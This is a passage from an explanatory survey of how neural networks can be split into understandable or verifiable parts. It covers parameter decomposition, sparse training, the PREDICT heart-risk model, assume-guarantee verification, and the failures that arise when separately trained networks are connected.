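where c is the chance that the model needs the second piece when it needs the first. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, a value chosen here for illustration, c has to be above about 0.6.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters because they found most pieces readable on their own. Their clearest example is a component for opening angle brackets, with pieces in two layers. They did not tune α carefully. The method links only pieces that the model needs at the same token, so it can miss an attention function in which one piece acts at "is" and its partner acts at an earlier "there". Bushnaq and colleagues show that many pieces make sense individually, but not that an expert could replace thousands of pieces with a manageable number of modules.

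### Decomposing only what matters for a task

Someone who wants to check how a model writes one kind of code may not need to take apart everything else. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) applied the earlier method with random removals to small transformers. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that Christensen and Riggs ran it on isolated prompts, which constrains the pieces too little. The pieces have to work for the chosen prompts but can do anything on inputs that those prompts never produce, so removing one can have unpredictable effects on other text.

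Vigouroux and Sharkey avoid this by training on two streams of text at once. On the target text, the pieces have to reproduce the model's output by themselves. On general text, a catch-all matrix supplies everything the pieces don't cover, and training still penalises the use of any piece. Functions used only on general text therefore move into the catch-all. On a toy model with 100 known functions, the method found exactly the three targeted functions in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

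They then used the same four-layer language model as Bushnaq and colleagues and targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces only approximated the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. It matched the original less closely on every other language they tried, with a divergence of at least 2. Given English, it tended to repeat "the".

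The model also uses many of the 1,638 pieces for other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not delete all of them to remove its knowledge of CSS. They did find some pieces specific to CSS, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages.

Their most precise edit was to a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside its token matrices. Python programmers nearly always write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both lines. A targeted decomposition found 248 pieces. Deleting those specific to one line removed that completion and left the model's predictions on general text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. The researchers then took two pairs of matching pieces and swapped the directions that the pieces in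 each pair write to. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had never rewarded the pieces for working after a swap, so this is good evidence that they are the right ones, although short memorised lines are an easy case.

Targeting a few inputs also makes the pieces coarser. On the smaller model, the two import lines need 1,708 pieces from the full decomposition but only 77 from the targeted one. Two functions that are always active together on those lines can end up in the same piece, and the expert would have no reason to suspect that they are active separately on other inputs.

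A network may also have two mechanisms for the same job, either of which would be enough. Minimality then favours leaving one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate layers, and the targeted method moved many of the duplicate pieces into the catch-all. They found early signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. As with Yavuz's separate sets of neurons, an expert could approve or delete one mechanism without knowing that the other exists.

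### Training a network that is easier to split

The methods described so far analyze networks that have already been trained. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections is less able to combine unrelated functions.

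They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well, replacing the values of everything outside it with averages. The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

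The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies the type to the place where the string should end. The main components of this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an expert could reasonably look at them all.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model leave out the second bracket. The model did make this mistake, which the researchers had not known about, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. However, the circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network,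 and other components that the researchers left out of their description have 1,217 more.

These circuits were also small and chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues showed that each circuit is sufficient for its task and that removing it severely harms the model. Such tests may not show that an account is complete. The six pieces for "her" were also sufficient, and removing one of them from the full model changed its answer, yet they were far from a complete account. Gao and colleagues also say that replacing values with averages is an imperfect test.

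Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether an expert could understand sparse models one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as when the current token is "import" or "from". A rule could apply to at most half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply could undo at most 25%. The rule then had to keep working on new text.

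| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Sparse training makes a large difference, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that a short rule about neighbouring tokens can't express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

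Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones. This is a far higher interpretability tax than the small one Helm-Burger thought a company might accept.

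A sparse model could still help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models with *bridges* that translate internal values between each sparse model and an existing ordinary model. They changed the value that records the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked, so they don't show that the two models work alike in general.

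Sparse training limits the number of connections but not where they go. Engineers can also train for modularity by sorting neurons into groups and penalising weights that connect different groups. The goal is a matrix like Simon's, with all the large entries in blocks along the diagonal. Forbidding connections between groups altogether would remove 750,000 of the million weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs split into four equal groups, whereas a penalty lets training keep any connection useful enough to outweigh it. The connections between groups that survive are the ones that matter most to the network's performance, and an expert has to check them as well as the groups.

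## Checking each part and then the connections

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that someone can understand every part of a system, and how the parts connect, without understanding the system. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network that runs on it, but he doesn't know what goes on inside the trained network.

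Wentworth thinks the same problem affects safety. A person could watch one logic gate while a program runs and confirm that it does nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously. He criticizes, among other proposals, the idea of hiring ten thousand researchers and giving each one a small circuit to interpret. The more pieces there are, the more of the work lies in combining what people have learned about them, which he considers the central unsolved problem.

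Transistors are an extreme case, because only voltages pass between them, and voltages don't help someone understand how a network recognises a cat. At the other extreme, the car model's four tables pass on words a buyer would recognise, and eight of their rows prove a claim about every unsafe car. A model with thousands of parts, or with interfaces nobody can name, is closer to Wentworth's transistor example.

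### A hypothesis for each part and each join

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make the same concern a requirement: "Composition itself requires explanation." Suppose one part of a medical model computes a risk from a patient's age and another computes one from blood pressure. An expert who understands both parts still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them, or lets one change the effect of the other.

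The method starts by drawing the model as a directed acyclic graph of simple operations. Someone then writes a hypothesis about what each part of the graph does and gives evidence for it. For example, the hypothesis might be that a part produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. If the part computes b(age − 50)² with b positive, a line of algebra proves this. For a more complicated part, the evidence may have to come from experiments, such as removing the part and seeing what changes. Such evidence is weaker because an untested input could still contradict the hypothesis.

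Wherever parts meet, someone also writes a hypothesis about how their outputs combine and gives evidence for it. An explanation is complete when it has two kinds of coverage. *Structural coverage* means that every operation in the graph belongs to a part with a hypothesis. *Compositional coverage* means that every connection between parts has one too. Wentworth can explain every transistor and how the program uses them, but his explanation would be the same whatever weights the network had learned, so it includes no hypothesis about what this particular network does.

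Hypotheses can cover every part of a model and all be true without helping anyone understand why it makes a particular prediction. In a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, for example, the hypothesis for each input gives its weight, and the hypothesis for the join is that the weighted inputs are added together. Merry and colleagues suggest grouping the inputs under meaningful headings, such as lab results and medications, and explaining one group at a time. If the inputs have no meaningful groups, they expect the explanation to fail.

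Merry and colleagues also argue that ordinary neural networks fail the test because there are too many ways to divide them. Even a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, and so about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of them. But this rules out only trying every set, which the methods that find parameter subcomponents don't do. They present their test as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still have a good explanation of another kind.

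### A heart-disease model in clinical use

Their main example is PREDICT, which about a third of primary-care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, stroke or related illness within five years. Its designers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. The model computes

risk = 1 − S^exp(η),

where η is a sum of contributions from twelve facts about the patient. S is the chance that someone with η = 0 avoids these illnesses for five years, which is 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men.

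Merry and colleagues wrote a hypothesis for each of the twelve facts, one for each of four groups of facts, and one for how the groups combine.

| Group | Facts |
|---|---|
| Demographics | age, ethnicity, deprivation, family history |
| Biomarkers | blood pressure, cholesterol ratio |
| Behaviour and other conditions | smoking, diabetes, atrial fibrillation |
| Treatment | drugs for blood pressure, for cholesterol and against clotting |

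The hypothesis at every join is that the contributions to η add. Since the risk depends on exp(η), adding contributions multiplies their effects. Smoking multiplies a woman's *hazard*, the rate at which these illnesses occur, by 1.86. Diabetes multiplies it by 1.72 at average age, so the two together multiply it by 3.2. For a woman with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol and no other risk factors, having both raises the five-year risk from 1.7% to 5.3%. An expert who understood each effect but added the extra 86% and 72% would expect 4.3%.

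The connections are this simple only because Merry and colleagues put the model's three interactions inside the parts. In one interaction, diabetes matters less as people get older. They assign it to the diabetes part, which therefore also needs the patient's age. The hypothesis for age is that each extra year raises the risk by 7–8%, but for a woman with diabetes and average blood pressure the increase is about 5.5%. The age hypothesis mentions that diabetes changes the effect, but an expert has to look at the diabetes part to find out by how much.

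Some of the hypotheses contradict their own evidence. In one, ex-smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who have never smoked, but the model's figures are 9% for women and 8% for men. In another, diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 and multiplies it by 1.4 at age 70, but the published coefficients give 2.5 for women and 2.2 for men at 40, and about 1.26 and 1.21 at 70. Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with an AI tool, spent about two hours refining it and then reviewed it by hand. The paper still has a placeholder for the number of hours the review took.

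These errors are easy to fix, but the test requires every hypothesis to be valid, so strictly speaking PREDICT doesn't pass until someone fixes them. The errors also show that full coverage doesn't mean the hypotheses are right. The paper reports 100% for both kinds of coverage because every part and join has a hypothesis.

Even correct hypotheses would describe only the model. Merry and colleagues say that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". For example, PREDICT gives a woman with average blood pressure who takes blood pressure drugs a 40% higher hazard than an otherwise identical woman who doesn't. The difference arises because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk, not because the drugs raise it. If a doctor changed this input to "no" to see what stopping the drugs would do, the model would show a lower risk, and the doctor could draw a dangerous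 conclusion from a part that works exactly as its hypothesis describes. Only data about patients can show whether the predictions are accurate. PREDICT does well on one such test, with a slope of 0.98 between predicted and observed risk (1 is ideal).

### Matching guarantees to assumptions

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* applies the same idea to proofs. Each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. For two networks N₁ and N₂ in a row, the rule is:

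if N₁ turns every input in A into a value in B, and N₂ turns every value in B into an output in C, then the two together turn every input in A into an output in C.

The proof about unsafe cars has this form, with "poor" technical quality as the only value in B.

For numerical outputs, B is usually a range. Suppose someone has proved that N₁ always outputs a value between 0.2 and 0.7, and that N₂ is safe for any input between 0 and 0.8. Every value N₁ can output is safe for N₂, so the combination is safe, and nobody has to analyse the two networks together.

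Now suppose the proof for N₂ covers only inputs between 0 and 0.6. The argument fails because the proof doesn't cover values between 0.6 and 0.7. The combination may still be safe. N₁ might never output more than 0.58, if 0.7 was a cautious estimate, or N₂ might be safe up to 0.7 without anyone having proved it. An engineer could try to prove either of these, or restrict the inputs to N₁. Without such a proof, N₂ may receive inputs that nobody has checked, which is a common problem when people connect separately trained networks.

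*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach for machines controlled partly by neural networks. Engineers might verify that a perception network's estimates are accurate to within some limit, and separately that a planner behaves safely as long as the errors stay within a limit. They can then check that the two limits match.

### Splitting a network to fit in memory

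Verifiers are programs that can prove some properties of a neural network without splitting it. For each layer, they calculate a range guaranteed to contain every value the layer could produce, then check whether the range for the final output satisfies the property. On large networks, they run out of memory. CoVeNN, which Duong, Shriver and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), avoids this by splitting the network into successive pieces and giving them to an existing verifier one at a time. Where possible, it cuts between layers, at points where few values cross, and late in the network, while making each piece as large as the verifier can handle.

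The difficulty is finding a range for the values at each cut. Suppose a piece outputs two numbers that are each between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1. Separate ranges for the two numbers lose the connection between them, so the check on the next piece has to allow for both being 1 at once. Small losses like this accumulate from layer to layer, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything.

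CoVeNN therefore looks for a narrower range that it can still prove. It searches for inputs that make the values at the cut as low and as high as possible, which gives a range that is probably slightly too narrow. It then picks a range between this one and the cautious one and tries to prove it with the verifier. If the proof fails, the verifier still outputs how far the values might fall outside that range, and CoVeNN widens the range by that amount. In the paper's example, two values cross the cut.

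| Range | First value | Second value | Can the verifier prove that the first piece stays inside? | Is it narrow enough for the second piece? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | yes | no |
| From the search | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | no | not needed |
| In between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | no | not needed |
| Widened | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | yes | yes |

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 problems, 20 for each of seven networks. Four of the networks were ResNets, a standard design for classifying images, and three were autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. Each ResNet problem was to prove that no change within a small limit to a particular image could change the network's answer. Each autoencoder problem was to prove that the rebuilt image would stay close to the original. The table compares CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, the better of the two whole-network verifiers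 they tried.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without narrowing | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total proved, out of 140 | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

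CoVeNN cut the 110-layer network into three pieces, and splitting alone was enough to prove 13 of its 20 properties. Narrowing the ranges made no difference for this network but was essential for the autoencoders. On the smallest ResNet, which already fitted in memory, CoVeNN proved no more than NeuralSAT did alone. CoVeNN returned "unknown" for the other 45 problems, which doesn't show that those properties are false.

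The largest of these networks has about 706,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart. Each proof also covers only one image. CoVeNN places its cuts to save memory, so the values that cross them have no particular meaning. Someone who read a whole proof would learn that certain numbers stay within certain ranges, but not how the network recognises a cat.

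### One controller for each kind of turn

Parts can have clearer meanings when engineers divide up the task instead of the layers. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a simulated racing car around a track without hitting the walls. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, normal left turns, normal right turns, sharp left turns and sharp right turns. One network handles sharp turns and another handles everything else, with left turns treated as mirror images of right turns. Other networks identify the kind of segment the car is in from 21 laser measurements of the distance to the walls.

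Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which specify the car's position, direction and speed. The proof has two steps:

1. From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
2. The exit region of every segment lies inside the entry region of whatever segment comes next.

Together these prove that the car can safely complete any track made of the five kinds of segment, including tracks that nobody has simulated. Straights can be any length above a minimum, so they need an extra argument that the car keeps returning to a safe position as it moves forward.

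The networks that identify the segment can be wrong. A sharp turn looks like a straight until the corner comes within the laser's range of five metres, so the car may start with the wrong controller. Ivanov and colleagues verified each segment with all the networks working together, including the cases in which the wrong controller was steering. This makes the guarantee much stronger, but it means they couldn't check each controller entirely on its own.

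Ivanov and colleagues split the entry region for each turn into 1,000 small regions, and checking each of these took between about 6 and 12 hours on average. The four turns took roughly 36,500 hours in total, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each check used one core. Only about 5% of the time went on the neural networks, and nearly all the rest went on tracking where the car could be. To keep the problem manageable, they made the entry region only about 8 centimetres wide, on a track 1.5 metres wide, and required the car to face almost straight ahead. The guarantee applies only to a car that starts within these limits, and only in the simulation.

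Dividing the task also made training easier. The researchers trained single networks of several sizes on one complete track, and none finished a lap safely.

### Ten reliable stages

Many systems can be expected to succeed only with high probability, not with certainty. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) studied systems whose parts learn by trial and error, such as controllers that each cross one room of a maze. Each part has a set of starting states, a set of finishing states, a time limit and a minimum probability of success. They proved that if each part meets its minimum from every starting state, the whole system succeeds at least as often as a simple model of the parts predicts.

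For stages that run one after another, the prediction is a product:

P(all succeed) = P(stage 1 succeeds) × P(stage 2 succeeds, given that stage 1 did) × …

If each of ten stages is at least 99% reliable given that all the earlier ones succeeded, the whole is at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, reliable. To guarantee 99% for the whole, each stage would have to be about 99.9% reliable. With 205 stages, the number of parameter subcomponents the small language model needs for an average token, 99% reliability at each stage would guarantee only about 13% for the whole. Combining proofs that hold with certainty doesn't weaken the guarantee in this way.

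The stages don't have to be independent, but each stage's probability of success has to be conditional on all the earlier ones succeeding. A controller might succeed 99% of the time from typical positions in a doorway but much less often from the edge, where the previous controller tends to finish. Neary and colleagues deal with this by requiring each part to meet its minimum success probability from every starting state.

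In Neary and colleagues' main test, the system had to cross a maze with a probability of at least 95%. The shortest route passed through rooms containing lava, and the planner calculated that the controller for one of these rooms had to succeed 97% of the time. The controller never got above about 88%, because each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The system then switched to a longer route through five other rooms, each with a required success rate of 99%, which gives an overall probability of 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. It learned to cross the maze in less than two million training steps, while a single network needed about thirty million. The researchers point out that this comparison is unfair, because they gave only the divided system information about how to split the maze into rooms.

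The theorem is exact, but the probabilities used in it are estimates. Neary and colleagues ran each controller 300 times from randomly chosen starting states. Even if all 300 runs succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is at least about 99%. That rate is also an average over starting states, whereas the theorem needs the rate for the worst one. The predictions did closely match the measured success rate, so the estimates seem good enough for planning a route, but they would be much weaker support for a safety guarantee.

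### Proving most decisions and flagging the rest

A system can also be useful if people can verify only some of its decisions, as long as it identifies the others. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, combine a large network with one or more small ones that each answer yes or no. The final answer is

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_large),

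so it is yes if any of the networks says yes. They make the small networks simple enough to convert into decision diagrams, in which a program can check logical properties exactly. If a check proves that a small network ignores gender, then anyone it approves would also have been approved with a different gender. When no small network says yes, the large network decides, and the system flags the decision as unverified.

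Brassart and Simon tested this on four standard datasets about people. The table gives the results with a single small network, trained before the large one.

| Data | Yes decisions that the small network makes | Cases that should be no, but get a yes from the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 94% | 26% |
| Diabetes | 87% | 32% |
| Titanic (survival) | 80% | 15% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 75% | 28% |

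The errors in the last column are final, because the large network can't reverse a yes decision. Every no decision comes from the large network, so none of them is verified. This is a serious gap for fairness, since people who suspect discrimination have usually received a no. Even if the small networks' decisions provably don't depend on gender, the large network could approve extra men and no extra women.

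Conversion is also practical only for very small networks. With ten neurons in one hidden layer, it took 3.5 seconds for 15 yes-or-no inputs, about 100 seconds for 20 and 45 minutes for 25. The income data have 113 such inputs, so although a small network makes 94% of the yes decisions, converting that network could still be impractical.

### Who checks the specification

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, called the *specification*, so it can be correct even when the model's answers are wrong. A small network can be proved to ignore gender and still approve a quarter of the people it should reject. CoVeNN can prove that small changes to a photograph of a cat never change a network's answer, even if that answer is "dog". By contrast, people can understand how all of PREDICT's parts work together, but nobody has proved a safety property of it.

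The specifications of a system's parts also need to fit together. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety property that the whole system should have, and uses it to derive a specification for the neural network alone. One proof then shows that the network meets this specification, and another shows that the system is safe with any network that meets it. Engineers write the specification once, in a language called Vehicle. Software translates it into a training objective for the network, questions for a verifier, and code for a proof assistant, which checks mathematical proofs about the rest of the system. This makes it less likely that the two proofs rely on slightly different versions of the specification.

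Deriving the network's specification can be the hardest step. Ivanov and colleagues note that a requirement such as "never hit a wall" is often difficult to turn into a condition on a network's inputs and outputs, because the car's next position depends on every steering decision so far. So they verified the car and its networks together, one segment at a time.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that when a verifier finds a property false, it produces a counterexample anyone can test, but when it reports a property true, it gives no evidence. These tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, and researchers have found bugs that made them declare unsafe networks safe. If a verifier also wrote out its proof, a separate program could check the result.

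A separate program can't check whether the specification describes the right behavior. People who know the task have to do that, such as doctors for PREDICT or engineers for a car, and they need to read the assumptions about the world as carefully as the safety property. The walls are the only obstacles in the racing car's specification, so a controller that drove into other cars could still satisfy it.

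## What goes wrong when separately trained networks are connected

Suppose one team trains a network to estimate a car's comfort from photographs, and another trains a network to turn comfort and safety into a verdict. Each team tests its network and then freezes its parameters. Even if both networks pass, the combination can fail in ways that neither test would reveal.

### Correct values in training, estimates in use

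The second team may have trained its network on comfort scores from people who had sat in the cars. In use, the network receives the first network's estimates instead, and it has not been trained to account for how reliable they are.

Suppose the true scores and the first network's errors both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to the scores. For simplicity, suppose the second network only has to output the true score. If it trains on true scores, it learns to copy its input, which is perfect in training. In use, its input is the first network's estimate, and copying that gives a mean squared error of 1, the same as always outputting 0. Halving the estimate would cut the error to 0.5, but the network doesn't learn to do that from true scores.

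A proof about ranges would not catch this, because an estimate can be badly wrong and still lie within the range the second network was proved safe for. Reliability figures for a chain of parts have the same weakness if they come from tests on correct inputs.

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) examined a system that writes captions for photographs from a list of words that its first part detects. The list included "cat" for 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained a cat, so at least four in five of these detections were wrong. A caption writer trained on correct lists would probably have repeated most of these errors in its captions.

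Engineers can avoid the mismatch by training both parts together, though this can change what the values passed between them mean. They can also freeze the first part and train the second on its estimates, but the second part then adapts to the first part's particular errors.

### Different codes for the same quantity

Networks usually pass each other lists of numbers. One network might represent comfort by the first number in the list, while another spreads it across the whole list. Each can do its own task perfectly and still be unable to use the other's lists.

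Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, measured this with eight tiny networks. Each had to look up the value for a given key, passing the information through a list of four numbers. Four networks trained on the task alone, while the other four also had to make the numbers follow an agreed code. All eight reached 100% accuracy. Bagheri then fed the four numbers from one network into the second half of another. Networks that shared the code were still right every time, but those trained on the task alone were right only 35.65% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few networks, and Bagheri's interval for it runs from 28 to 100 percentage points.

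An agreed code helps networks share only the facts it covers. In another experiment, networks had to pass on four facts, each with four possible values, before finding out which fact the question was about. When the agreed code covered three of the facts, other networks read those three correctly 95.3% of the time. They read the fourth correctly 25.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Each network could still recover its own fourth fact almost perfectly, so an expert who checked only that the information was present would have approved an interface that didn't work for that fact.

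A network that has read every message correctly so far may still misread other valid messages. In a further test, eight networks read each other's lists correctly in all 7,168 exchanges. When Bagheri gave them idealised lists, with a 1 for the right value and 0 elsewhere, their average accuracy was 93.75%. A new network whose messages were closer to this ideal could therefore cause errors.

### Stitching two networks together

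If nobody agreed on a code in advance, engineers can train a small translator. In *model stitching*, they take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, freeze both, and train only a connecting layer S between them:

output = B_late( S( A_early(x) ) ).

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to find out whether different networks learn equivalent things. According to *NinaXander* (2026), they built a "Franken-CNN" from two image networks, in some cases joining one trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined separately trained networks of the same design through a simple connecting layer, with little loss of accuracy.

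Those networks were fairly small, and many of the pairs had trained on the same images. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied large vision models that had trained on different data for different purposes. They joined two 24-layer models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and tested the result on classifying satellite images. When they joined the models after layer 2 and trained the connecting layer only on the task, accuracy was 25.1%. The two models alone, each with a simple classifier on top, scored 46.7% and 53.5%.

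Training the connecting layer to imitate the values the second model normally has at the join didn't solve the problem. The remaining differences were tiny, but the frozen layers after the join amplified them. Mai and colleagues got better results by training the connecting layer first to reproduce the second model's final values, and then on the task. This raised accuracy to 51.7% for the join after layer 2. For a join after layer 22, it raised accuracy from 68.6% to 71.8%, well above either model alone.

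Some of that improvement could come from the connecting layer itself, since it learns from examples of the task. To check, Mai and colleagues added the same kind of layer to each model on its own. The connected models still did better, so the second model was contributing something.

The connecting layer is therefore another part to check, and it can do more than translate between the two networks. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) removed the last layer of a network trained on photographs and connected the rest to the last layer of a network trained to recognise birdsong. They paired ten kinds of photograph with ten kinds of bird and trained the connecting layer to match them. The combined network put 88.4% of the photographs in the paired bird class, while the birdsong network had scored 78.0% on real birdsong. Accuracy was lower when the networks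 were joined at earlier layers, with the earliest join scoring 15.4%. In another test, they replaced the first network with random noise that formed a separate cluster for each class, and a network trained on photographs sorted the clusters with 100% accuracy.

Smith and colleagues also joined a digit-reading network to itself and trained the connecting layer to shift every answer by one, so that an image of a 7 was classified as an 8. Someone who checked only the frozen layers would have found nothing wrong. High accuracy after stitching shows that the connecting layer learned a usable mapping between two sets of values, but not that the values mean the same thing.

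*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, which requires the connecting layer to make the second network's later layers behave as they do in the original. Engineers have also begun to use stitching for maintenance. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars, so that the part that chooses how to drive can keep working after the part that interprets camera images is updated.

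### Parts that depend on each other's faults

Suppose the first part always reads 2 too high, and a second part trained on its readings has learned to subtract 2. For a true value of 10, the first part gives 12 and the second gives 10. If an engineer corrects the first part, it gives 10 and the second gives 8. Each part fails when tested against its stated job, but the whole system passes its test until someone repairs one of them.

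Retraining the second part would solve this case, but retraining isn't always enough. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system for self-driving cars whose first part estimates distances from the shift between two cameras' images. Later parts use these estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the first part with a version that had a lower average error in estimating the shift.

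| Distance | Error, old version | Error, new version |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Up to 20 metres | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20 to 40 metres | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 metres | 1.12 | 1.20 |

Even after the later parts were retrained on the new estimates, one car detector's precision score fell from 39.9 to 38.8. Most cars are fairly far away, where the new estimates are worse, so the average error was the wrong thing to improve.

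The result for pedestrians is more surprising, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. One detector's score still fell from 34.4 to 27.6, though another's hardly changed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and so learned less accurately what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimates raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

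Their theory divides the error of a two-part system, beyond the lowest error possible, into three amounts:

extra error = information lost by the first part + error from the limits of the second part's design + error from imperfect training of the second part.

A better first part can increase any of these. For cars, the better first part probably lost information that the detector needed. For pedestrians, it kept the information, but the detector didn't learn to use it.

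A third part can also depend on how two earlier parts differ. If one of them improves until it always agrees with the other, the third part loses the information it got from their disagreements, and the whole system may perform worse. According to Wu and colleagues, these problems arise because trained models, unlike ordinary software modules, have no explicit specification of what they do.

### Finding the part to blame

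Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried to work out which part of the captioning system most needed improvement. The system has three parts:

1. A detector looks at the image and lists words from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a score for each.
2. A language model, much simpler than today's, turns the words into 500 likely captions without seeing the image.
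3. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best.

In one example, the final caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. The mistake alone doesn't show which part an engineer should fix.

So the researchers simulated the repairs by paying people online to correct the output of one part at a time for 1,000 images. For example, these workers removed wrong objects from the detector's list and added missing ones, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and people judged the new captions.

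| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the activities lowered the result by 0.7 points, which is only seven images and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can do harm. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". With the corrected list, the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Nushi and colleagues point out that designers sometimes tune later parts to suppress the errors of earlier ones, so a repair can expose new failures.

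The table is a better guide to the detector and reranker than to the language model. People could delete the language model's bad captions but not write better ones, so 59.3% may understate what a better language model would achieve. Even a perfect reranker could help only the 80.8% of images that had a satisfactory caption among the top ten. The corrections were also close to ideal, so an engineer improving a real part would probably gain less. The corrections cost $1,850 in total, much less than rebuilding three parts to see which one matters.

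The 2018 study used the same images to build Pandora, a set of tools for describing when such a system fails and which parts are involved. Pandora groups images by subject and trains small decision trees to predict whether people will accept the caption. Some trees use the content of the image, and others use the state of each part, such as the detector's confidence in the words in the caption.

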